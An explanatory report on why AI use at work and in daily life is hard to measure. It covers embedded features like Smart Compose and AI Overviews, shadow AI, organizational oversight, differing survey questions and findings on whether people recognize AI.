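# Measuring AI Use That Users Do Not Notice and Organizations Do Not See

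## How AI reaches people at work and how organizations keep track of it

Artificial intelligence (AI) reaches people at work in two forms. A standalone AI tool is a product that people open to use AI, such as the chatbot ChatGPT. An embedded AI feature is an AI function inside software whose main purpose is something else, such as sentence completion in an email program or a written summary above a search engine's links. Someone who accepts an email program's suggested words may not have decided to use AI, whereas someone who opens a chatbot has, and can usually remember it afterwards.

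This makes AI use hard to count. Survey researchers depend on what people notice, remember and are willing to admit. Employers depend on what their staff and suppliers tell them and on what their own monitoring detects.

### One working day

An office worker in Ohio, whose employer uses Google Workspace, Google's package of email, documents and video calls for organizations, writes an email. Gmail suggests the end of a sentence, and she keeps it. Nobody at her company had to switch on this feature, called Smart Compose, because Google turns its "smart features" on by default for organizations everywhere except the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the UK. An administrator can set a different default, and each user can override it. The same setting controls the sorting of mail into Primary, Social and Promotions, so a person could see the setting without thinking of AI. According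 to Google's *Turn Smart Compose on or off for users*, the feature is also on by default in Docs and Slides.

When Google suggests words for an email, the worker writing it sees the suggestion, but the recipient sees an ordinary email that does not mark which words Google supplied. Google runs the feature and can count the suggestions that people keep, while the worker's employer has only the finished message.

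At eleven she joins a video call, and a summary of it arrives afterwards. Google lists recording, transcribing and summarizing notes among its Workspace smart features. Here, the host has often chosen to have notes taken, or an administrator has set them up for everyone. People in the call can usually tell that software is taking the notes, but a colleague who receives the text a week later, pasted into another document, may not know that software wrote it. The summary is also the most lasting record of the day, since it can become the only account of the meeting that anyone reads.

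After lunch she looks up a regulation on Google Search and reads the paragraph at the top, an AI Overview. Neither she nor her employer asked for it. Google shows one when its software calculates that generative AI would be especially helpful, and Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes the overviews as a core feature that users cannot turn off. This was still true in November 2026, when Tangermann (2026) complained about it in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews*. A user can select a "Web" filter after searching to see only links. If she is signed in, her account history may include the search. According to Google's *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* (2026), she can now keep that history and still opt out of AI training. An ordinary web log at her employer would show a visit to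 Google whether or not an overview appeared.

An employee pastes a draft report into her personal ChatGPT account and asks for a shorter version. She chose to use AI, so she knows about it, but her manager may not. The conversation, including the report, is now stored in an account her employer does not control. It may also have left a trace on the company network. Canale and Soulis (2026) point out in *Detecting Shadow AI* that network controls can detect employees pasting text into a browser chatbot. If she uses her own phone and mobile connection, she leaves no trace on that network.

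The episode that would most worry a security team is also the one the worker could describe most accurately, and her employer has a fair chance of detecting it if it happens on an office computer. The autocomplete and the search summary probably wouldn't worry anyone, and the employer has almost no record of either.

### Three routes into an organization

The familiar way for AI to reach people at work is for their organization to buy it. The organization decides it wants an AI product, reviews it, signs a contract and tells staff they may use it. Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that the company sells alongside its office software, is a common example.

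AI also arrives when a supplier updates software that the organization has already approved. The product keeps its name and contract while its functions change. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 executives, managers and other leaders at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organizations between December 2025 and April 2026, and heard a good deal about such updates. One participant said that "vendors were effectively turning [features] on". Another found the mention of AI "embedded in small text" in upgrade notes, and a third complained that suppliers change the underlying model whenever they want, without saying which model is running. The search summary in Ohio arrived in much the same way, except that many employers have no contract with Google for its search engine and never reviewed it.

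The last route is workers adopting AI on their own. They usually choose a public chatbot, and all but one of the 27 organizations reported such use. Technically skilled staff have more options. Administrators at some of the operators could install whatever they liked, and one participant described colleagues who had built their own systems for answering questions from company documents. The organization learned of these systems only when the people who built them wanted to share them.

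Slow purchasing contributes to this third route. One interviewee said that an organization on five-year planning cycles cannot move fast enough for a new technology, and another recalled that people were already using ChatGPT by the time the policies arrived. Even when official tools were available, staff who found the approved assistant lacking kept using the public one alongside it.

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed people in charge, who report what has come to their attention, so the interviews are better evidence of how AI enters organizations than of how much of it is there. The participants had seen no unapproved AI agents (programs in which a language model acts on a computer by itself). Canale and Soulis, writing in November 2026, describe agents as already running on company laptops, often not listed in any inventory. Both accounts may be right, since they cover different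 organizations and slightly different dates. The leaders also may not have been in a position to notice agents.

In all three routes, an organization normally approves a product, and workers then find new purposes for it. A participant in the Australian study described staff using approved technology, on data they had permission to see, in ways that nobody had assessed. Whether that counts as approved use depends on whether the organization approved the software or the task.

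### How oversight ordinarily works

Most organizations that try to keep track of AI rely on some mix of approval before purchase, a list of systems, and a duty to disclose.

Approval begins when somebody asks to buy a product. Specialists in security, law and data protection then examine it before the organization pays. This procedure works well for a new product with "AI" in its description. But nobody submits a request when a supplier updates an existing product or when an employee opens a free chatbot account, so the specialists do not examine either one.

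The list, or AI inventory, records the AI that an organization uses, commonly with one entry per use case (a particular purpose, such as sorting job applications). The US federal government keeps one for its agencies. The obvious sources for an inventory are purchase records and the departments themselves. A department that does not think of its email program as AI will not report it. Compilers who work from purchase records will miss any AI that went unnoticed at the approval stage.

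Under a disclosure duty, which may come from an employer, a profession or a law, workers themselves must report when AI helped produce a piece of work. This can reveal the use of personal chatbot accounts, which the other two methods miss. However, workers cannot report AI use they did not notice, and they may be unwilling to report the use they did notice.

Australian law requires operators of critical infrastructure to register their assets, report cyber incidents and maintain a risk management program. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues argue that such rules rest on the same assumption, that an organization introduces risky capabilities deliberately, inside systems with known boundaries and owners. When AI arrives informally, an operator can appear compliant while lacking the records to show what happened.

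An organization's AI policy may not clearly cover AI features added to software the organization already uses. Surrey Police's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) applies to AI that the force designs, develops or procures, and to the use of AI tools such as ChatGPT. It clearly covers a chatbot. A sentence-completion feature added to an email program the force bought years ago is less clearly covered, because the force didn't procure the program as AI and an officer might not regard the feature as a tool. The force also asks suppliers to comply with the policy, but this helps only if they announce what they have changed.

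### From shadow IT to shadow AI

AI that escapes these procedures is usually called "shadow AI". The name comes from "shadow IT", an older term for technology that employees use without the IT department's approval. The practice goes back at least to the first personal computers. In late 1981, staff at Bank of America began bringing them to work and charging them as office supplies. The following summer, the purchasing department noticed unusually large bills from a computer shop. A purchasing department can't detect the use of free chatbots this way because they produce no bills.

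Canale and Soulis cite a review of 107 studies of shadow IT that concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate its extent. The literature also treats most of the people involved as well-meaning workers trying to get their work done when official tools are slow to arrive or not very good. Generative AI made the problem more visible. In 2023, Samsung banned employees from using such tools after learning that some had put sensitive company code into a public chatbot.

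The term "shadow AI" is borrowed from "shadow IT" and fits imperfectly. Shadow IT was usually something that could be found, such as a program on a disk or a subscription on an expense claim, whereas pasting a few lines into a web page installs nothing. Definitions of shadow AI also differ. Some are based on lack of approval and others on concealment, although a worker may use an unapproved chatbot openly. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues extend the term to unreviewed AI features inside approved software, where the worker may have broken no rule and may not know there is anything to hide.

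### Four kinds of use

Four labels are more useful than the single one. Use is *unrecognized* when the person does not know that a feature is AI, or does not notice having used it. It is *unapproved* when the employer has not approved the AI being used for work, whether or not anyone has forbidden it. It is *undeclared* when the person knows of it but does not report it to an employer, reader, client or survey. It is *consequential* when it changes a decision, a record or a belief that matters to someone.

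The AI use in the morning's email can go unnoticed by the worker while still being visible to her employer. Suppose the employer has reviewed and approved Smart Compose, and the worker accepts its suggestion "see you on Thursday" without thinking of it as AI. She has nothing to declare because she does not know she used AI, and the phrase makes no difference to the email.

A case from Birmingham, England, falls under all four. In October 2025 a safety group convened by the city council barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, largely on the advice of West Midlands Police. A police paper for the group cited a match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place. According to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the invented match came from Microsoft Copilot, as did some key claims about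 disorder in Amsterdam. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the committee on January 6, 2026 that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. Six days later he wrote to correct himself. The committee saw evidence suggesting that nobody had authorized the use of Copilot and that staff had not at first told him about it.

| Kind of use | The autocompleted email | The Birmingham case |
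|---|---|---|
| Unrecognized | Yes: the worker does not think of the suggestion as AI | Yes: the chief constable took the output for a search result |
| Unapproved | No: the employer has approved the feature | Apparently: the evidence suggests that nobody authorized it |
| Undeclared | No: she does not know of any AI use to report | Yes: staff did not at first tell the chief constable |
| Consequential | No: the phrase changes nothing | Yes: false claims entered the police case for the ban |

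The four labels apply here only because several people handled the same material. Nobody can fail to declare a use they do not know about, so the same act cannot be both "unrecognized" and "undeclared" for one person. In Birmingham, people lower in the hierarchy knew about the AI use, but those above them did not. In August 2026 the police watchdog for England and Wales, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating a staff member who had allegedly taken inaccurate information from AI searches and done nothing to keep it out of briefings. It had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

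It is also hard to say how "consequential" Copilot's output was. It certainly changed the written record and what a chief constable told Parliament, but it is much less clear whether the safety group would have imposed the ban without it, because the police had other reasons for recommending one. The group made its decision on October 16. A police letter of October 10 already contained some of the AI-derived claims, but the invented match appeared only in a paper for a later meeting, on October 24, when the group reconsidered the ban.

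AI use can have consequences even when the user is fully aware of it. Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, describe an English case in which a police officer gave Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked for a statement that would meet the higher harm category for sentencing. Prosecutors relied on the statement at the hearing, and the defendant received 44 months in prison. A duty to tell the court about the AI use might have helped, but training officers to notice AI features would not have, since this officer had typed the instructions.

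## What counts as using AI

The police officer who asked Copilot for a victim's statement used AI by any definition. The office worker in Ohio who let Gmail finish her sentence is harder to classify, and researchers who count people like her will find far more AI use than those who don't.

Published figures on AI use differ widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys from the end of 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and about 78% of the labor force worked at a firm that had adopted AI of some kind.

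All three figures can be right. The 18% is a share of firms, so a two-person bakery counts as much as a bank. About 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees. Firms with 250 or more make up less than 1%, but they employ 56% of the workforce and are the most likely to use AI. The 78% comes from a survey of senior leaders, with each firm weighted by its number of employees, so it includes many people who work for a company that uses AI but never use it themselves.

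### Units of counting

Besides choosing whether to count use by firms or by workers, researchers have to decide what counts as a single use. The table shows five possible units applied to the Ohio worker's day, with invented numbers.

| Unit | Meaning | Her day |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A product that people open to use AI | 1: ChatGPT |
| Feature | One AI function inside other software | 3: sentence completion, meeting notes, search overview |
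| Event | One occasion on which AI produces something | 43: 40 suggestions, 1 set of notes, 1 overview, 1 shortened report |
| Output | A piece of work that contains AI material | 11: 9 emails, the meeting summary, the report |
| Use case | A purpose for which someone uses AI | 4: correspondence, meeting records, research, editing |

She used AI once or 43 times. The count of events consists almost entirely of autocomplete, and it would nearly double if Google made Gmail offer suggestions twice as often, even if she typed exactly as before. A count of use cases has the opposite weakness. "Correspondence" remains one entry whether one employee or ten thousand send emails that Gmail helped to write. (US federal agencies list their AI by use case, under a definition of their own.)

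AI use could also be measured by spending. In its *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, suggested that the US Census Bureau ask firms how much they spent on AI products in 2025. The foundation conceded that software and AI may become harder to tell apart as suppliers build machine learning into existing products. Spending would also miss most of the Ohio worker's AI use, because her employer already pays for Gmail and nobody pays for Google Search. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that free software was among the most common ways for firms to adopt AI, and the most common in manufacturing and retail.

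### Exposure, invocation and acceptance

Even a single event can involve three acts. *Exposure* means seeing an AI output, *invocation* means asking for one, and *acceptance* means keeping one. The Ohio worker saw 40 Gmail suggestions and asked for none. If she kept 12, then 40, 0 and 12 could each reasonably be reported as her "AI use".

The distinction between starting an AI tool and using its output hardly matters with a chatbot, because the same person usually does both. For example, someone might ask ChatGPT for a shorter report, read it and keep it. With AI meeting notes, the person who turns on the software may not be the one who reads or reuses the summary.

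The U.S. Census Bureau's definition of AI is a useful test for harder cases. A footnote in its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) defines AI as computer systems and software that can perform "tasks normally requiring human intelligence", including decision-making and language processing.

A spam filter easily qualifies as AI, since it processes language and makes decisions. But the worker never asks it for anything, and she sees nothing when it works correctly. If it hides a customer's order, it affects her day more than all 40 suggestions did, even though she would not notice any exposure, invocation or acceptance.

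Some spelling correctors only compare each word with a dictionary, which few people today would call AI, while others use a language model. The red underline looks the same either way. *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* (Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar difficulty with voice recognition, since early systems relied on rules and statistical methods that would not count as AI now. If a spelling corrector changes words automatically, a person also accepts the change just by not undoing it.

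When the worker reads a suggestion and rejects it, she has been exposed to AI without accepting its output. A researcher who examines the worker's sent emails will find no trace of the suggestion, although it may still have influenced what she typed instead. When a search summary appears that the worker didn't request, she is exposed to AI without invoking it. Acceptance is hard even to define in this case, because she has no button to press to accept the summary. She may believe it and act on it, or she may scroll past.

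Almost any firm with an email account would count as an AI user if the Bureau's definition were taken literally. Far fewer firms answer yes, so most respondents must have a narrower idea of what counts.

### How the Census Bureau changed its question

Every two weeks, the Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 of the 1.2 million businesses in the sample. From September 2023 to October 2025, it asked each business whether it had used artificial intelligence "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. The Bureau listed "machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents, voice recognition, etc." as examples. In November 2025 it kept the two-week period and the examples but began asking whether the business had used AI "in any of its business functions".

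The U.S. Census Bureau deliberately kept its original question narrow, asking about the use of AI in production "rather than to carry out simple tasks like drafting emails" (*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). A firm that used AI only to write marketing emails could honestly answer no.

A firm that uses AI could also answer no by mistake. The person filling in the survey may not think of a familiar program as AI, or may think the question is about something more advanced. The U.S. Census Bureau planned interviews to test a set of additional AI questions. The first aim listed in its *Cognitive Interviewing Protocol* (2024) is to find out whether respondents can answer them as intended.

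The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the share of firms using AI had climbed to about 10% under the old question, then jumped to 17% under the new one. Economists at the St. Louis Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, attribute the jump to uses in areas such as marketing, administration and finance that the old question had left out. Hardly any of it can have been new adoption, because so little time passed between the two questions.

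The wording then stayed the same for almost a year. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), by the healthcare consultancy Kent Applied, tabulates the Bureau's results, which rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. This rise is much better evidence of growth than the earlier jump, although some of it could still come from people becoming quicker to recognize AI or more willing to admit using it.

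The Bureau changed the question again on October 19, 2026, following an executive order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, noticed that the examples had also changed and now include forecasting, pricing and customer service agents. The first two results after the change were 24.2% and 25.0%, with no sign of another large jump. A small effect would be hard to see because the figure sometimes moves by more than a percentage point between surveys with identical wording.

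### Europe's list of technologies

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, instead coordinates a survey across 32 countries that gives firms a list of eight AI technologies, including speech recognition, image recognition and natural language generation. A firm that uses any of them for any business purpose counts as an AI user, and then reports what it uses AI for.

European firms report both whether they use AI at all and whether they use it in production, so their answers show how many AI users a question about production alone would miss. Only about 21% of the EU firms that use AI use it in production, compared with 35% for marketing and sales and 31% for organizing business processes. On average, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is about five times the share using it for production.

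The St. Louis Fed's economists used this relationship to estimate what a broader question would have found in the US. In early 2025, about 7% of American firms said they used AI in producing goods or services, a higher share than in any European country except Austria and Sweden. If American firms resembled European ones, about 34% of them would have been using AI for some purpose. The same calculation gives 45.4% when it starts from the October 2025 figure of 10%. When the Bureau asked the broader question a few weeks later, 17% of firms said they used AI.

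The higher projection deserves less trust because it starts from 10%, which is above any figure in the European data. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI in production in 2025 ranged from 1% in Serbia to 9% in Sweden. But even the lower projection is twice what the Bureau found.

One possible reason, which economists at the St. Louis Fed emphasize, is the form of the question. A list of eight technologies may remind people of things that a general question about AI does not. The European survey also leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but the economists found that leaving such firms out of the American figures makes little difference.

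Older American surveys fit this explanation. When the Census Bureau gave firms a list of technologies, just under 6% reported using at least one of the five related to AI in 2017. When it asked about AI by name, 3.2% reported using it for 2016 to 2018. But a longer list may also count technologies that aren't AI. In a 2021 survey of manufacturing plants, which Dinlersoz and colleagues also discuss, 23% of plants used some form of AI, but only 13% did when a stricter definition was applied to the same plants' answers.

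Another explanation is that American firms read the old question more broadly than the projection assumes. For a consultancy, writing a report is producing a service, so one that used AI to write reports could already have said yes before November 2025. A factory that used AI to write advertisements probably said no. Allen reports that measured use rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing when the question changed, which fits this explanation. If many service firms were already counting their office work as production, multiplying the old figure by five would overestimate use.

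The American question also centers on the business's use of AI, which is not quite the same as its employees' use. Alongside the reworded question, the Bureau asked firms whether their employees used AI to help with tasks such as writing emails and summarizing documents. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found such use in 23% of firms and AI use in a business function in 18%, so some employees were using AI in firms that had not adopted it themselves.

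### Britain's figures

The ONS also uses a list of technologies and counts a business as an AI user if it uses any one of them, whether a single employee tries a chatbot now and then or the whole company depends on AI. On this measure, about 35% of UK businesses with ten or more employees were using AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023. Large language models were the most common technology, at 18%, followed by tools for creating visual content, at 16%.

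British businesses appear to use AI at a higher rate than American ones, and company size doesn't fully explain the gap. Among businesses with 250 or more employees, the ONS found 49% using AI in June, while Willison's chart of Census Bureau data shows about 41% of American firms that size using it in October. But in surveys of workers from early 2026, the order was reversed, with 43% of American workers and about 36% of British ones saying they used generative AI or AI at work. It would be odd for British firms to be ahead while British workers were behind, so differences in the survey questions are a more likely explanation than anything peculiar to British business.

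A second British survey produced a much lower figure, with 16% of businesses reporting that they used AI. For *Artificial Intelligence Adoption Research* (2026), which the UK's technology department (DSIT) commissioned, interviewers telephoned 3,500 businesses with at least five employees between February and May 2025 and asked to speak to the person in charge of technology. The survey took place a year before the latest ONS survey and included smaller firms, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict. DSIT also acknowledged that its approach could not reveal shadow AI, since technology managers can only report the use they know about.

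Lists have a weakness as well. In DSIT's longer interviews, businesses that used AI were often unsure which technologies their products relied on. Someone who doesn't know whether her accounting software uses machine learning can't reliably tick a box marked "machine learning".

Senior executives give the highest figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI.

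| Survey | Who answers | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, until October 2025 | Firms of all sizes with employees | AI in producing goods or services | About 10% at the end |
| US Census Bureau, from November 2025 | Firms of all sizes with employees | AI in any business function | 17%, rising to about 25% |
| Eurostat | Firms with 10 or more employees | Any of eight technologies, for any purpose | About five times the 4% for production |
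| ONS | Businesses with 10 or more employees | Any technology on a list | About 35% in June 2026 |
| DSIT | Technology leads at firms with 5 or more employees | At least one AI technology | 16% in early 2025 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Senior executives in four countries | Active use by the firm | 69% |

### Four steps from an act to an answer

AI use shows up in a survey only if the person answering recognizes it as AI, judges that the question covers it, and is willing to admit it.

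Take some invented numbers. Suppose that 80% of a company's workers used AI last week. Of those workers, 70% recognize that they did. Of the workers who recognize it, 90% think that the question covers what they did, and 80% of those are willing to say so. The survey will then find

80% × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 = about 40%.

Out of 100 workers, 80 used AI, 56 knew they had used it, about 50 thought their use counted, and about 40 said yes in the survey. The survey missed half of the users, although no single drop looks dramatic.

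If the company asks a narrower question, and only half of the workers who recognized their use think it counts, the result drops to about 22% even though no one's behavior has changed. The Census Bureau's change in November 2025 had the opposite effect, because a broader question raised the result.

A researcher can't work out the fractions from the final figure alone. A figure of 40% would also fit a company where only half the workers used AI, all of those users recognized it and thought it counted, and 80% of them admitted it. Telling the two companies apart requires measuring at least some of the steps separately. Taking each fraction from a different survey is also risky, because each one applies only to the people who passed the previous step.

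In a survey of firms, one person answers for everybody, so the second step depends on what that person has heard about their colleagues. Dinlersoz and colleagues give email response prompts as an example of AI that is easy to overlook. They warn that respondents may report insignificant use as no use and will not report use they don't know about. In late 2025, about 10% or 11% of those answering the Census Bureau's question chose "do not know". The Bureau includes these responses in the denominator when it calculates the share of firms using AI. Excluding them would have raised the share from 18% to about 20%.

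The calculation also assumes that nobody says yes by mistake or to make a good impression. Allen suggests that security worries may once have made firms reluctant to report AI use, while executives may now feel pressure to report it as a sign of efficiency. A survey figure can therefore be too high as well as too low.

### Whether trivial uses should count

There is a good argument for not counting spam filters, spelling correctors and suggested email endings as AI use. If they count, almost everyone uses AI, and the figure no longer separates companies that have reorganized around the technology from those that just have email. Economists need that distinction to study whether AI raises productivity, and the Census Bureau tried to preserve it in its original question.

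The broad surveys give this argument some support. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 69% of firms used AI, but the executives who responded spent an average of only 1.5 hours a week using it themselves, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The 69% figure alone could easily suggest a much bigger change.

But a use that is trivial to an economist may matter a great deal to someone else. A security team cares about a single confidential report pasted into a chatbot, even if that saved almost no time. It is also hard to know in advance which uses will be trivial. In Birmingham, a seemingly trivial use of AI, checking an old football fixture, put a match that never happened into a police paper.

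If researchers let respondents decide what counts as using AI, each will draw the line in a different, unknown place. It is better to count broadly and ask separately how extensive each use is. The ONS began doing this in June 2026. Its survey found that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI, but only 10% of those users, or about 3.5% of all businesses that size, said they used it extensively.

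## Use that people do not recognize

When the ONS asks businesses how extensively they use AI, it relies on people knowing when they are using it and roughly how often. The office worker in Ohio may keep Gmail's suggestions without knowing that AI produced them, or she may know this but guess that she keeps three a day when she keeps twelve. A label on the suggestions would tell her that AI produced them, but she would need a count to know how many she keeps.

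Researchers have studied whether people know they are using AI mostly in everyday apps and search engines, while they have studied how well people judge their own use mostly in chatbots and AI assistants, which few users could mistake for anything else.

### What Gallup's 64% measures

The most widely quoted figure on unrecognized use comes from Gallup (2025), which reported that nearly all Americans regularly use products with AI in them and that "almost two-thirds are unaware they do so". Working with the nonprofit Telescope, Gallup surveyed 3,975 US adults online between November 26 and December 4, 2024. The respondents came from a panel that Gallup recruits by random sampling, which makes the results more trustworthy than those of a poll that anyone can join.

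Gallup asked people whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, and 36% said they had. It also asked about six common kinds of product, and 99% had used at least one. The "almost two-thirds" figure is the 64% left after subtracting 36% from 100%, and does not come from a question about awareness.

News outlets and researchers have described this remainder differently. Jones (2025), in *Most people don't know they're using AI in their everyday apps*, explains that Gallup asked two separate questions. Tech Brew's *Many Americans may not be aware they're using AI* reverses the figure, giving 64% as the share who reported using such products. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* reports that only 36% "realize that these products use AI", which is closer but still inaccurate, because respondents answered a question about their own use that week. Someone who used ChatGPT on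 Monday could truthfully say yes without knowing that her map app used AI.

The share of people who don't recognize the AI in a particular product could be well above or below 64%. Jones reports that most respondents knew that assistants such as Siri and Alexa use AI, but fewer knew that weather, map and streaming apps do. Since only 36% said they used AI last week, some of the 64% counted as unaware must know that Siri uses AI. Perhaps they hadn't used it that week, or didn't think of it when asked.

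The list of products raises a further problem. Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* lists the six kinds as navigation apps, virtual assistants, weather apps, streaming services, shopping websites and social media. It would be hard to go a week without using any of them. Someone who checks tomorrow's temperature counts toward the 99%, and so does someone who opens Netflix to watch a film she had already chosen. The forecast may come from equations describing the atmosphere, without machine learning, and Netflix's recommendations didn't affect her choice of film. It seems harsh to call these people unaware if they told Gallup that they hadn't used AI.

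Gallup researcher Ellyn Maese gave Axios a similar explanation, that people are confused about "what is just a computer program versus what is truly AI". Experts also have trouble telling the two apart, as the spelling corrector showed. The survey's definition of AI, which Tech Brew quotes, is nearly the same as the Census Bureau's and just as hard to apply to a weather app.

The survey still offers questionnaire designers a useful finding, which is that in late 2024 a general question about AI did not make most Americans think of the apps on their phones. In a later Gallup poll that named particular types of AI, reported use was higher for the familiar types, with 65% reporting frequent use of personalized content and 45% using voice assistants at least weekly, compared with less than a third for generative AI. The two polls used different questions, so the gap between 36% in the first and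 65% in the second doesn't measure the effect of naming the technologies. But it fits the experience of statistical offices that count more users because they show firms a list of technologies.

### Knowing about AI and noticing it

Pew Research Center, a US research organization, has tested people's knowledge more directly by asking Americans to identify six common uses of AI in daily life. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* reports that many could recognize common examples, but fewer got all six right. People who use the internet regularly did better. Because Pew asked about particular uses, its test measures recognition better than Gallup's subtraction does. However, the survey question itself reminds people of AI, so someone who answers correctly may still not think of it when using the product.

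Americans have become more familiar with AI as a subject. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share who had heard or read a lot about it rose from 26% in December 2022 to 48% in February 2026, while the share who had heard nothing fell from 15% to 3%. In 2026 Pew dropped a sentence from the question that explained what AI is, but this can't account for the rise, because the share who had heard a lot had already reached 47% under the old wording.

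People who have heard about AI don't necessarily recognize it in an email program. In the February 2026 survey, Pew asked 5,119 adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and 3% search engines. No separate category for email, maps or streaming reached 3%.

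This is weaker evidence of ignorance than it looks, because a person who thinks of a robin when asked to name a bird still knows that a duck is one. The answers show what people treat as the typical example of AI, and so what they are likely to have in mind when a survey asks about "AI" without explaining the term. If chatbots have become the typical example, some people may be less inclined than before to count a suggested sentence ending as AI, even though they have heard far more about AI. Nobody seems to have tested this.

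There is also good evidence that many people recognize AI outside chatbots. Brookings cites an earlier Pew survey in which 57% of adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a week, although only 33% had ever used a chatbot. At least 24% must therefore have believed they regularly encountered AI elsewhere. In February 2026, 36% said they interacted with AI several times a day or more, and another 30% said between several times a week and about once a day. Pew presents these figures as how often Americans *think* they interact with AI. Without a record of what the same people did, nobody can tell whether they underestimated their interactions, or by how much.

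### AI summaries in search results

Researchers have come closest to such a record for search. For *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online*, Pew Research Center bought the March 2025 browsing histories of 900 US adults who had installed tracking software on their devices. The histories contained about 2.5 million page visits, and Pew used a program to retrieve the text that a visitor to each address might have seen.

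During the month, 58% of the 900 people made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary, while 13% visited the website of an AI tool such as a chatbot or image generator, and 10% searched for anything to do with AI. Counting only visits to AI tools would have missed most of the people who came across AI in a search.

Both numbers miss some use. Pew could detect summaries on Google but not on other search engines. Its data also left out apps and most work computers, which probably affects the chatbot figure more, since people can use ChatGPT through an app. In August 2024, a third of US adults told Pew they had used a chatbot at some point. That isn't comparable with visits in a single month, but it is a reason not to rely too much on the exact ratio between 58% and 13%.

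The study measured only exposure. Pew did not ask the 900 people whether they had noticed any summaries, and some may have scrolled past them. Pew also retrieved the pages itself, so it could not be certain that each person had seen exactly the same text. The group was also unusual because, according to Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online*, its members had all answered a pilot survey in November 2023 and were still willing to share their browsing more than a year later.

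*Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* reports a July 2025 survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago. According to MarketBeat, 60% of Americans said that they used AI to find information at least some of the time. This is almost the same as the 58% who had a summary in their search results, but the match does not show that nearly everyone who sees a summary knows it. The two figures come from different people and different periods, and many of the 60% may have been thinking of ChatGPT, so the percentages could describe largely separate groups.

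To find out whether people recognize an AI summary, a researcher has to know who saw one and then ask them. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) did this in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* with 2,004 US adults recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Each person viewed an invented page of search results on raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page had a summary labeled "AI Overview" at the top or in the middle for 1,608 people, and no summary for the other 396. The study mainly tested whether the summaries shifted people's views, which they did.

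Afterwards, Xu and colleagues asked everybody whether the results had contained an AI summary, and 387 people, or about 19%, gave the wrong answer. Some missed a summary that was there, and others reported one that wasn't.

The 19% is therefore not the share of people who overlook AI summaries, but other numbers in the study put an upper limit on that share. Of the 1,608 people who had a summary on their page, 1,214 said they had noticed and read it. The other 394 said either that there was no summary or that they had skipped it, so at most about a quarter reported no summary when there was one.

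This might still understate how many people did not know. Participants could answer only yes or no, so someone who hadn't noticed could have guessed correctly. If all 387 wrong answers were random guesses, about as many other people would have guessed correctly, and nearly 40% of participants would not have known. That assumption is extreme, because some people were probably sure of their wrong answers.

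Xu and colleagues suggest that the label was easy to miss because its type was fairly small, and that people who know little about AI may have read the summary as another part of the page. Carelessness doesn't seem to fully explain the result, since those who failed to recognize the summary spent an average of 91 seconds on the page, only ten seconds less than those who recognized it. One participant later wrote that they had answered "no" by mistake because they had concentrated on other parts of the page.

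The experiment's task was in some ways easier than remembering AI use in ordinary life, because participants saw one page and were asked about it within minutes. An office worker trying to remember last Tuesday's searches has a harder task, but she had a reason to care about her results. The participants saw a page they hadn't asked for, on a subject chosen at random. The experiment shows that a visible label does not guarantee recognition, but its 19% figure is not a good estimate for any real search engine.

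### Misjudging known use

People can also be wrong about AI they know they are using. Three relevant studies each compare what people say with a record of what someone did.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) recorded AI use in an experiment with 498 US adults. Each did four small tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you message, with a chatbot directly below the answer box. Participants counted as using AI for a task if they typed at least one prompt, which they did on 47% of tasks. A separate group read the tasks and chose AI for 33% of them.

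The gap was wider for the easy versions of the tasks, where the second group chose AI 20% of the time and the people doing the work used it 38% of the time. For the harder versions, the figures were 46% and 57%. On five of the tasks, an average of about 2% of people said they would want AI's help, but 21% to 54% of those who did the tasks used it. One of these tasks was naming the color made by mixing white and black.

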